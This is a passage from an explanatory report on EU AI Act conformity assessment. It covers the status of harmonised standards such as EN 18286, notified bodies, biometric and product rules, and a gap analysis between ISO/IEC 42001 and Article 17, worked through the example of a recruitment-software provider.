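EN 18286 supports the check of the quality management system and covers one sentence of Article 11. If it is still the only standard the Commission has cited when the company prepares its release, the company needs its own solutions for everything else in Articles 9 to 15. It can still use internal control, because for recruitment software this procedure does not depend on standards.

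Annex IV requires a detailed description of these solutions and a list of any other standards the provider has applied, which could include ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. An entry for Article 9 might read:

> The Commission has not cited a standard for Article 9. We used the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 as a guide and checked our work against the article itself. In the January 2028 test, we estimated that recruiters wrongly rejected 11% of qualified applicants who mentioned a disability and 10% of other qualified applicants. Our limit for the gap between these rates is one percentage point. The attached report gives the sample sizes, the uncertainty and our reasons for this limit.

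An inspector may disagree with the limit but can see what the company did and ask for the evidence. The statement "We manage risk in accordance with ISO/IEC 23894" would be much less useful, because that guidance lets the company decide what to count.

A few presumptions in the Act do not depend on harmonised standards, though none of them covers accuracy or human oversight. If a provider trains and tests its system on data that reflects the setting in which people will use it, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirement of Article 10. Since July 2026, an AI system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, and meets that law's conditions.

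The Commission can also fill gaps by adopting common specifications under Article 41, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The standards bodies have missed the Commission's deadline, which is one possible ground for doing so. But there must also be no cited standard for the requirements concerned, and none expected within a reasonable period. For risk management, it would be hard to argue that none is expected while a draft has a planned publication date.

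Common specifications can cover Articles 9 to 15 but not the quality management system of Article 17. They bind providers more tightly than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal common specifications once it cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements.

These rules may change. In October 2026, the Commission proposed to clarify when it can use common specifications and to let companies use interim results of standards work to support conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The ranking company can't rely on a proposal, so it should prepare its own justification.

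### Which of the requested standards are ready

The European Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers the ten subjects listed in the table below. The enquiry and planned publication dates come from catalogue entries of June 2026, and the entries marked "in development" come from Portail Qualité's July list. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a notice on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October.

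| Subject | Article | Standard | Latest known stage | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 | No date found |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry since 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | No date found |
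| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 | No date found |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281 for computer vision; no general standard listed | In development, July 2026 | No date found |
| Robustness | 15 | None listed | Unclear | No date found |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Quality management system | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Cited, October 2026 | Already published |
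| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | No date found |

The gaps for accuracy and robustness may be due to renumbering. ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body, earlier listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on both subjects. That draft now covers transparency, which was previously covered by prEN 18229-1 along with logging and human oversight. The July list contains only major standards, so a draft on accuracy and robustness may exist under another number.

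Some of the drafts depend on each other. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the logging draft, requires prEN 18228, which in turn requires prEN 18229-1. The logging draft also requires ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft in June 2026. The Commission's request asks the standards bodies to avoid chains of references. It also forbids a standard from claiming to cover legal requirements that only another standard addresses. A provider may therefore need several documents to obtain the presumption of conformity for a single article.

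Even a complete set of standards could leave gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers threats specific to AI, such as manipulated training data, and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The Commission requested no separate standard for technical documentation, the subject of Article 11. It expected the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, to cover that article in full, but the quality management standard, EN 18286, covers only one sentence of it.

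The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027. Of the three drafts with planned publication dates, only the cybersecurity standard would appear before then. Because a harmonised standard must be based on a request, anyone who objects to a standard published after the expiry date could question whether it counts as harmonised. The Commission can avoid this by extending or replacing the request in time. It did so in June 2025, after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

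### Biometric systems

Suppose the ranking company also develops software that analyses the voices of customer service callers and tells staff which ones are angry. This is emotion recognition, one of the three biometric uses in point 1 of Annex III. The others are identifying people at a distance and sorting them by sensitive characteristics.

The company may use internal control for the caller software if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are available, to meet Articles 9 to 15. It needs a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied an available common specification. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part.

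For now, the company should plan for a notified body. Even if it has applied the only cited standard, EN 18286, in full, its argument for assessing its own system is weak. Article 43 refers to standards that help to demonstrate compliance with Articles 9 to 15, and EN 18286 covers just one sentence of these articles. If that were enough, a provider could assess its own facial recognition system on the basis of its record-keeping.

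The rule for biometric systems is less clear when the Commission has cited only some of the missing standards. It does not expressly call for standards covering every requirement. But its purpose is to let a provider assess itself where accepted specifications exist, and a requirement without one falls outside that purpose. On a cautious reading, the company needs a notified body until standards or common specifications cover all the requirements that apply to its software.

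Under Annex VII, the company applies to one notified body of its choice, which assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where necessary, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require more evidence from the company, and the notified body must run adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the company's tests. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

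If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". Under Article 44, the certificate is valid for up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in an Annex I product. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

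The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically, and the company must tell it about any change to the software that could affect compliance. A company with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, by contrast, might release a new model without telling its certification body.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks), as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75(1e), it is also responsible for assessing any of these systems that need third-party assessment before release. The Commission has a notified body carry out the assessment on its behalf, and the provider pays for it.

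This mainly concerns biometric systems, because the Act leaves most AI in regulated products to national authorities. If a very large professional network built applicant ranking into its platform, the AI Office would supervise the network, but the network would still carry out its own assessment of the ranking under Annex VI.

### AI in regulated products

An electric ride-on toy car might use a camera and AI to brake before it hits something. The AI protects the child, so it is a safety component. EU toy safety law lets manufacturers assess their own toys if they have applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, a notified body has to examine the toy.

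Under the new Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the toy procedure, which then includes the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. The assessment also covers the quality management system of Article 17, which the earlier wording did not expressly include. The manufacturer can integrate this system into a quality management system it already has under product law. Any notified body involved has the same access to data and models as under Annex VII.

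Suppose the car's manufacturer has applied all the toy standards, but the Commission has not yet cited all the AI standards. Article 43(3) allows self-assessment "only if" the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The manufacturer can't meet this condition, so it needs a notified body.

But the same subparagraph states that high-risk status does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. It adds that manufacturers need not choose a third-party assessment only because their product contains a high-risk AI system, if product law does not require one. Toy law does not require one here, because the manufacturer has applied all the toy standards. On this reading, the manufacturer can assess the car without a third party.

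The stricter reading is more convincing. If the later sentences overrode the condition, the condition would have no effect. Under the stricter reading, both have a purpose, because the later sentences prevent an authority from demanding a notified body when the manufacturer has applied both sets of standards. Recital 20 of the Omnibus, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, supports this reading because it describes a provider that relies on harmonised standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act. A manufacturer that follows the lenient reading risks selling its product without a valid assessment.

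The word "all" could be a problem even after the Commission has cited every standard it requested. If no standard covers the rest of Article 11, for example, the toy manufacturer still fails the condition unless the Commission adopts a common specification. The duties for these products begin on 2 August 2028, so there is time to close such gaps. The dispute matters little for most medical devices above the lowest risk class, because they need a notified body anyway.

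The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. In its summary *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick expects this to leave companies with one set of standards to follow instead of two. However, under the recitals, these joint standards should build on standards already cited under the AI Act, so they are likely to come even later. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already provide equivalent protection, so that the corresponding AI Act requirements can stop applying.

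Machinery no longer follows this procedure because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, whose products are subject to only a few provisions of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own cited standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, a manufacturer can use those cited or adopted under the AI Act to obtain a presumption of conformity with the machinery rules on AI.

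### Finding a notified body

A provider that needs a notified body has to find one with the right designation. The new Annex XIV lists codes for regulated products, the three biometric uses and different AI technologies. For the caller software, a notified body would need the code for emotion recognition and probably also the one for processing signal and audio data. The list has no code for recruitment, so the ranking company apparently could not obtain an Article 44 certificate for its main product even if it wanted one.

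The legislators tried to increase the supply of assessment bodies. Bodies already designated under a product law can reuse their documents when they apply under the AI Act and, where the product law provides for it, submit a single application. They can also assess AI in those products before they receive the new designation, if an authority has already checked their compliance with certain AI Act requirements on independence and competence.

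This interim arrangement may end about six months before the duties for Annex I products begin. Article 43 requires the bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but according to recital 18, their interim power lasts only 18 months from 27 July 2026. The article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, so a body that has applied in time can argue that its power continues. A manufacturer would still be safer with a body already designated under the Act.

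Some certification firms may reasonably decide that biometric assessments aren't worth the investment. They would have to hire specialists and obtain a designation now, but most providers will be able to choose internal control once the missing standards are available. Apart from rare exemptions, a provider that finds no notified body and has no cited standards to apply can't lawfully release a new biometric system after 2 December 2027. The ranking company should therefore check the Commission's public list of notified bodies before it spends much on the caller software.

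### Where an ISO certificate helps

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can serve as evidence in each procedure but does not replace any step. Under internal control, the ranking company can use the audit reports from its certification when it checks its quality management system. It must still compare that system with Article 17, examine the software against Articles 9 to 15 and sign the declaration.

Under Annex VII, the company can show the certificate and audit reports to the notified body. This may help the notified body find the relevant records faster, but it still has to reach its own conclusion. The same applies to a toy or medical device manufacturer whose product must be assessed by a notified body.

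The ISO certificate is also not an Article 44 certificate, which a notified body issues for an identified AI system after assessing it against the Act. A customer who asks for proof that a notified body has assessed the caller software therefore cannot rely on the ISO certificate.

For recruitment software, however, the ISO audit may be the only outside review of the provider before release. The same is true of most other Annex III systems, since seven of the eight areas use internal control. The ISO auditors noticed the ranking company's missing impact assessment.

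## Building the quality management system of Article 17 from ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

Under internal control, the provider first checks whether its quality management system meets Article 17. The ranking company already has a certified AI management system, and in October 2027 it starts working out what else it needs before releasing its new model in the spring. Article 17(1) lists 13 elements, which EN 18286 turns into requirements. The right-hand column below gives the clauses that CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft sent out for enquiry, assigns to each element. The final standard numbers some clauses differently.

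| Point | What the provider must have | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and changes to the AI system | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 |
| (b) | Procedures for designing the AI system and checking the design | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| (c) | Procedures for development, quality control and quality assurance | 8.4 |
| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them | 8.4 |
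| (e) | The technical specifications it will apply, and its own solutions where harmonised standards leave gaps | 4.4 |
| (f) | Procedures for managing data, from collection to retention | 8.5 |
| (g) | The risk management system of Article 9 | 8.1 |
| (h) | A system for monitoring the product after sale | 9.4 |
| (i) | Procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Arrangements for communicating with authorities, notified bodies, customers and others | 7.3 |
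| (k) | Procedures for keeping records | 4.5, 8.7 |
| (l) | Resources, including measures to secure supplies | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) | A framework that makes managers and staff accountable for all of the above | 5.3.1 to 5.3.3 |

### From draft to citation

The enquiry on EN 18286 began in October 2025. It failed, so the national bodies had to vote on a revised text. That vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July, which may be a later formal step. It dates the standard's citation to 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

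The draft has no normative references, so a provider can apply it without following any other standard. That probably helped it move ahead of the drafts on risk management and logging, which depend on each other.

### Quality as compliance with the law

Quality in ISO 9001 includes what customers expect, whereas in the draft of EN 18286 it means fulfilling regulatory requirements, in particular those of the AI Act. Employers who love the ranking software for its speed might have no complaints for an ISO 9001 auditor. If the software didn't log its scores, however, it would lack quality under EN 18286, because Article 12 of the Act requires logging.

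EN 18286 is for organisations of any size and sector that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. The provider decides which AI systems its quality management system covers, but it has less freedom to choose than under ISO/IEC 42001, because Article 17 applies to the whole high-risk system that the provider sells. For example, if a company sells a high-risk system that contains a CV-reading component and a ranking model, a quality management system for the CV-reading component alone would leave the company in breach of the Act.

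### What EN 18286 asks for

#### A compliance strategy

The draft requires a written strategy for meeting the Act. For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, the provider chooses cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, its own solutions or a combination. If it uses other standards or its own solutions, it must record which requirements the cited standards and common specifications don't fully cover, justify its measures and show objective evidence that they work.

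An entry in the ranking company's strategy might read:

> The Commission has not cited a standard for Article 14 (human oversight), so we use our own solution. Recruiters can open every application whatever its score, change the order of the list and record why. In our test, each of 12 recruiters from four customers had to find and correct three deliberately wrong scores. They found 31 of the 36. The head of product is responsible and will review this entry when the Commission cites a standard, or by March 2029 at the latest.

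The result gives an inspector something to question, such as whether five missed errors out of 36 are too many.

#### The life cycle

The provider translates the law into requirements that developers can implement and testers can check. For Article 12, the ranking company could require the software to record every score with the time and the versions of the ranking model and the CV-reading component. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, consistent and testable, and someone must approve them before release.

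The draft separates verification from validation. In verification, the company checks that the software does what the specification describes. In validation, it checks that what the software does is adequate for the intended purpose. The software could pass verification because it displays each score correctly, then fail validation because recruiters read a score of 70 as a 70% chance of succeeding in the job. Test plans for both must include numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting the results. As in risk management, the company sets these limits itself.

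The provider also needs a process for managing changes, including unintended ones, such as a drop in accuracy when employers start using a new application form. For systems that keep learning, the draft describes how to plan changes in advance. The provider can document the data, tests and limits it will use for each update, and the possible combined effect of several updates.

#### Two sets of documents

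The documentation of the quality management system describes procedures common to all the provider's AI systems, while the technical documentation covers one AI system in detail. Under the draft, the quality management documentation should be written for auditors, in an official EU language, and be available to authorities and notified bodies.

The provider must also be able to trace each version of an AI system to its documents and to the businesses that received it. If version 4.2 of the ranking software has a fault, the company then knows which of its 150 customers to warn.

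#### Suppliers

Under the draft, the provider sets criteria for choosing suppliers, monitors their performance, re-evaluates them and remains responsible for outsourced work. These rules apply to data, software components and services such as labelling or model training, even if another part of the same organisation supplies them.

Suppose the CV-reading component relies on a language model from a much larger company. An 80-person firm can hardly send auditors to this supplier, but it can test each new version of the model on 500 sample CVs before using it. The draft requires the firm to define controls for the supplier as well as the supplied product, so the firm should also ask the supplier for notice of changes. Article 17(1)(l) includes security of supply, so the firm needs a fallback in case the supplier withdraws the model.

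#### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring starts when the provider puts the AI system on the market and continues until nobody uses it. The provider must monitor actively and systematically rather than wait for complaints. It must use feedback from inside and outside its organization, including from people affected by the system. If the provider can't observe the system directly, it must include monitoring requirements in the instructions for deployers where these are necessary to reduce risk.

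The procedures must define, where applicable, what counts as a breach of the quality objectives. The ranking company could define a breach as a single CV that the software can't read and scores as zero, ten similar complaints in a month, or a gap in wrongful rejections of more than one percentage point.

#### Serious incidents

Under the Act, a serious incident includes an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the ranking software can therefore be a serious incident even if nobody is injured. The provider has to investigate and report once it finds a causal link or thinks one reasonably likely. The draft gives these deadlines:

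| Incident | Report at the latest within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A first report may be incomplete. The draft's list omits when the reporting period starts, but under Article 73 of the Act the outer limit runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. The draft's two-day category is also narrower than Article 73's, which includes "widespread infringements", such as the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once.

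This omission could lead the ranking company to report late. On 5 June 2028, it learns that its software has been deducting points for parental leave in four countries. This falls under "other" incidents on the draft's list, which gives the company until 20 June to report it. If it is a widespread infringement, the report is due by 7 June. The company should check whether the final standard includes this case and take its deadlines from Article 73 either way. It also has to report to the authorities of the countries where the incident occurred, so it needs a contact for every country where its customers recruit.

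#### Consulting the people affected

Annex A of the draft describes how a provider can consult people whose fundamental rights its system may affect. The provider sets aside time and money, identifies the groups at risk, sets objectives, chooses a suitable method and explains the system to participants. Afterwards, it tells them the outcome of the consultation. The process should begin before design work, while the provider can still change the system's purpose.

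The annex is informative, and the main text only advises providers to consider consultation. An example in the draft calls it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" when developing AI to recruit or manage workers, but examples in standards are not requirements. The ranking company could therefore consult nobody and still conform. It would then have to guess which effects to test for, and could miss the effect of career breaks, which a trade union or a disability organisation might have mentioned.

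The annex also advises against observing a system's effects on people without their informed consent. The company should therefore not secretly change real applicants' scores to see how recruiters respond.

### What Annex ZA covers

The table in Annex ZA of EN 18286 mainly lists Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The draft also lists Article 72 on post-market monitoring, so a provider should check the final table before relying on that entry.

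Some entries have conditions. For example, the draft covers point (g), risk management, only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The ranking company must first prove this compliance by other means, so EN 18286 saves it very little work on this point.

The presumption of conformity does not cover Article 17(2) to (4). Paragraph 2 makes the effort proportionate to the provider's size. Paragraph 3 lets providers combine the quality management system with one required by another EU law, and paragraph 4 lets financial institutions meet most of Article 17 through their existing governance rules. A medical device manufacturer that merges two such systems must therefore show for itself that the combined system still meets the Act.

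The table also leaves out parts of the standard, which in the draft include competence, management review and the procedure for planned changes to systems that keep learning. The company has to follow the mandatory clauses among them to claim conformity with the whole standard. But describing its quarterly retraining the way the draft suggests does not create a presumption that the retraining is lawful.

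### Does the presumption reach Article 17 at all?

Under Article 40(1), high-risk AI systems that conform to harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal are presumed to meet the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, which contains the obligations of providers and deployers. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives EN 18286 a presumption of conformity only for the one sentence of Article 11 that the standard covers.

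The recitals of the European Commission's standardisation request also describe the presumption as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. The draft standard is inconsistent, because it defines essential requirements with reference to Section 2 but lists Article 17 under the heading "Essential Requirements" in its Annex ZA. There is also a logical problem, because Article 40(1) applies to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 sets requirements for an organisation.

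The EU's Medical Device Regulation expressly extends the presumption of conformity to requirements for manufacturers' quality management systems. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, though its legislators could have copied this one. They also left Article 17 out of the rule on common specifications, which makes it less likely that they overlooked the provision.

However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists quality management among the topics for which it requested standards. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith described the draft's purpose as providing a presumption of conformity with Article 17. If the citation had no effect for Article 17, citing nearly all of EN 18286 would have served no purpose.

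The literal reading has the better legal arguments, but an authority is unlikely to insist on it. The authority would have to explain why a company that followed the cited standard had still failed to meet Article 17, even though the Commission had accepted the standard for that purpose. A rejected applicant who sues the company has no such reason to avoid the literal reading. The ranking company should therefore follow EN 18286 and keep evidence for each point of Article 17(1), so that it can prove compliance even if a court denies it the presumption.

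### The gap for a company with ISO/IEC 42001

In the table below, "mostly", "partly" and "little" rate how much of each element a typical ISO/IEC 42001 system already supplies. The ratings are judgements, and another assessor might rate a few elements one step higher or lower. The last column follows the draft of EN 18286.

| Element of Article 17(1) | What the existing system supplies | What is missing | What EN 18286 asks for |
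|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | Little: a policy commitment to meet applicable requirements | A plan for each AI system, including its conformity assessment and later modifications | A written strategy and a process for reviewing changes |
| (b) Design | Partly: design procedures and records | A link between each legal requirement and a feature | Testable requirements, approved before release |
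| (c) Development | Partly: development procedures | Quality checks against the Act's requirements | Documented verification against specifications |
| (d) Testing | Partly: test procedures and reports | Acceptance limits derived from the Act; a fixed frequency after release | Test plans with limits; validation during and after development |
| (e) Technical specifications | Little: a list of relevant laws and standards | A decision for each of Articles 9 to 15 | Reasons and evidence wherever cited standards leave a gap |
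| (f) Data | Mostly: controls for origin, quality and preparation | Rules for retention and destruction that fit the Act | Processes from data planning to decommissioning |
| (g) Risk management | Partly: risk and impact assessments | Criteria based on harm to people; the order of measures in Article 9 | A risk management system for each AI system |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | Partly: monitoring of the system in operation | Regular data from deployers; feedback from affected people | Active monitoring until nobody uses the system |
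| (i) Serious incidents | Little: a plan for informing users | The legal definition, deadlines and an investigation procedure | Timely reports and a way for deployers to alert the provider |
| (j) Communication | Little: a general communication plan | Contacts at authorities and a procedure for their requests | Procedures for requests and for reporting nonconformities |
| (k) Records | Mostly: document control | Ten-year retention; links to software versions | Controlled documents, ready for inspection |
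| (l) Resources and supplies | Mostly: staff, tools and supplier checks | A fallback if a supplier drops out | Resource planning and supplier monitoring |
| (m) Accountability | Mostly: assigned roles | A responsible person for every element | A specific role that approves risk controls |

### What to reuse and what to write

Notes in the draft of EN 18286 show which passages come from ISO/IEC 42001. The requirement to document nonconformities is identical in both, so the ranking company can keep its existing form. The draft modifies the clauses on management responsibility, policy and objectives to base them on the law. For example, "Cut support costs by 10%" can be an AI objective under ISO/IEC 42001 but not a quality objective under EN 18286.

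The company can also reuse its document control, training records and management reviews. Its internal audits are worth keeping too. The draft mentions audit results as something a management review should consider but doesn't require internal audits, so a company that replaced its ISO system with only what the draft requires would lose a useful check.

BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* suggests that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system use the mapping between that system and the Act's obligations. This helps them find the relevant records, but the comparison table in the draft only matches clause headings. For example, it pairs "Product realization" with "Operation", which doesn't show whether a company's test reports are good enough. The table has no counterpart for the compliance strategy.

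The compliance strategy is the largest piece of new work because the company has to work out how to meet each of Articles 9 to 15. Incident reporting and contact with authorities require less documentation but need people who can act quickly. If an authority asks for documents or logs, someone must know where they are and have permission to release them.

### Can a percentage express the coverage?

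Sellers of compliance services sometimes advertise that ISO/IEC 42001 covers a certain percentage of the Act. The gap table can produce almost any figure. It has four elements rated "mostly", five rated "partly" and four rated "little":

| Rule for counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Any contribution counts | 13 of 13, or 100% |
| "Mostly" counts as one, "partly" as half, "little" as zero | 6.5 of 13, or 50% |
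| Only "mostly" counts | 4 of 13, or 31% |
| Only complete coverage counts | 0 of 13, or 0% |

All four results describe the same company on the same day and concern a single paragraph of a law with more than 100 articles. Many of those articles, such as the ones on fines and national authorities, are outside what any provider's management system could cover. A buyer who sees a percentage should ask for the list of items behind it and the rule used to count them.

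Claims about EN 18286 can be too broad as well. BSI describes the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", although most of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are outside its Annex ZA. CEN-CENELEC told consumers that the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The draft does require providers to deal with all four. But it leaves the technical detail to other standards, most of them unfinished, so a company could follow EN 18286 closely and still have a poor method for testing bias.

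### How false coverage comes to light

The ranking company's compliance manager first compares Article 17 with the statement of applicability. She finds a matching ISO control for nearly every element and marks them green. The chief executive is pleased but asks a developer to pick one requirement of the Act and trace it to the software.

The developer picks logging, for which the spreadsheet refers to control A.6.2.8. This control requires the organisation to decide when its AI system should keep event logs. Two years ago, the company decided to log only crashes. The software therefore doesn't record which version of the model produced a score, so the company can't reconstruct what happened if an applicant complains. An ISO auditor accepted the decision because the company had made and documented it, but Article 12 doesn't allow the company to log only crashes.

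The company then rehearses an incident. On a Thursday, a colleague sends the support team an invented letter from a trade union, alleging that the software has disadvantaged pregnant applicants in three countries. The support team follows the existing procedure and forwards the letter to a committee that meets on the first Tuesday of the month. By then, a two-day deadline would have passed, and nobody on the committee knows which authorities to contact.

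After these two tests, the manager changes eight of the 13 green cells and draws up a plan:

| Task | Responsible | Finished by | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the compliance strategy for Articles 9 to 15 | Compliance manager | 30 November 2027 | An outside lawyer tries to find a requirement without evidence |
| Log every score with the model and component versions | Head of development | 31 January 2028 | A tester reconstructs 20 past scores from the logs |
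| Replace the incident committee with two people on call | Chief executive | 15 December 2027 | A second, unannounced rehearsal |
| List the authority for each customer's country | Compliance manager | 15 December 2027 | A test call to each contact |
| Add monitoring data to customer contracts | Head of sales | 29 February 2028 | Ten employers send usable data |
| Agree a fallback for the language model | Head of development | 31 March 2028 | The software runs for a day without the supplier |

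The last column is more important than the third. Without it, the company could finish every document on time and have another green spreadsheet.

If the company had skipped the tests, it might have discovered the gap only when an authority asked for its logs, and the ISO certificate would not have satisfied that request.

### Lighter rules for smaller firms

With 80 employees, the ranking company counts as a medium-sized enterprise in EU law if it stays within the financial limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Digital Omnibus simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and for small mid-caps, the next category up. Under Article 63, some smaller firms may also meet certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way, but this does not exempt them from Articles 9 to 15, or from monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

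The company can save effort on organisation by giving the compliance manager several roles, using one manual for both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, and holding the management review as a quarterly meeting of four people. It still can't test fewer groups of applicants or take a month to report a serious incident, because a small provider's software can reject as many people as a large one's.

Because Annex ZA doesn't cover Article 17(2), following EN 18286 doesn't create a presumption that a simplification is proportionate. The company should write down each simplification and the reason for it. An inspector can check a reason such as "We have no separate quality department because three people make all release decisions, and the compliance manager can block any release."

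## Whether international standards could take the place of European ones

The ranking company now runs one management system for two standards. ISO/IEC 42001 gives it a certificate to show customers worldwide, and EN 18286 gives it the presumption of conformity. The company might reasonably ask why the EU didn't give legal effect to the international standard, which ISO and the IEC had published almost three years earlier.

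### Five routes into EU law

An ISO or IEC standard has no legal effect of its own under the AI Act. It gains legal effect most directly if CEN and CENELEC adopt the text unchanged and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

CEN and CENELEC can also change the text or add to it. This has worked well for medical devices. EN ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device manufacturers, consists of the ISO text and European annexes that map it to the EU's device regulations. The Commission has cited it, so a manufacturer can use the same standard in the EU and elsewhere.

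An international standard can also gain effect indirectly, when a harmonised standard requires readers to apply it. The draft logging standard prEN 18229-1 does this with ISO/IEC 24970.

The Commission could also write the content of an ISO standard into common specifications, provided it resolved the copyright issues. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications for the AI Act and might issue guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished European standards failed its assessment. Its attitude may be changing, though. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, the German body for occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes that in January 2025 the Commission linked common specifications to competitiveness for the first time.

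Recognition agreements between the EU and other countries are the weakest route, because they usually cover assessors rather than standards. Under Article 39 of the Act, an assessment body from a country with such an agreement may work as a notified body if it meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. A Canadian body authorised in this way would still have to assess products against the AI Act.

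| Route | Who decides | Result for ISO/IEC 42001 by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged adoption, then citation | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission | Adopted but not cited |
| Adoption with European changes, then citation | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission | Not used; JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead |
| Reference in a harmonised standard | JTC 21, then the Commission | The draft of EN 18286 borrows passages but does not require ISO/IEC 42001 |
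| Common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Not available, because Article 41 does not cover Article 17 |
| Recognition agreement | The EU and the other country | No effect on the standard |

### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

In January 2024, a few weeks after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024) predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt the standard and that it would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard". This was a reasonable guess at the time, because the Act was still a draft and, according to the law firm, the standards bodies were giving ISO/IEC 42001 the highest priority.

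CEN and CENELEC adopted the ISO text as a European standard in early 2026. The Estonian edition, listed by the national standards body EVS (2026), has been valid since 1 April, but its entry shows "None" under "Directives or regulations". The standard remained voluntary because it had no citation.

The Commission assessed whether the standard could cover Article 17 and decided that it could not. It told the Ombudsman that the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk (see Section 3) and that their management systems have different objectives. According to its scope, the standard is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet applicable requirements, whereas the quality management system of Article 17 exists to make high-risk systems comply with the Act, whatever else the provider wants to achieve.

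The Commission reviews harmonised standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and should concern the product's design and properties rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Tests should be reproducible. ISO/IEC 42001 would do badly on all of these points, since it applies to organisations and lets each one choose its own tests and limits.

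However, EN 18286 also applies to organisations and lets the provider set many limits, and the Commission cited it anyway. The checklist alone therefore can't explain why the Commission treated the two standards differently. Their different objectives are a more likely explanation. A provider that follows EN 18286 has to connect its choices to particular requirements of the Act, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company connect them to its own business goals.

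Adding a European annex to ISO/IEC 42001 would probably not have made it suitable for use under the AI Act. An annex can show which clauses correspond to which articles, but the committee would have had to change the definition of risk, and therefore also the risk assessment in clause 6 and the choice of controls that depends on it. The result would have been a different standard with a similar name, and a certificate for the ISO version would not have shown that a company met the European one.

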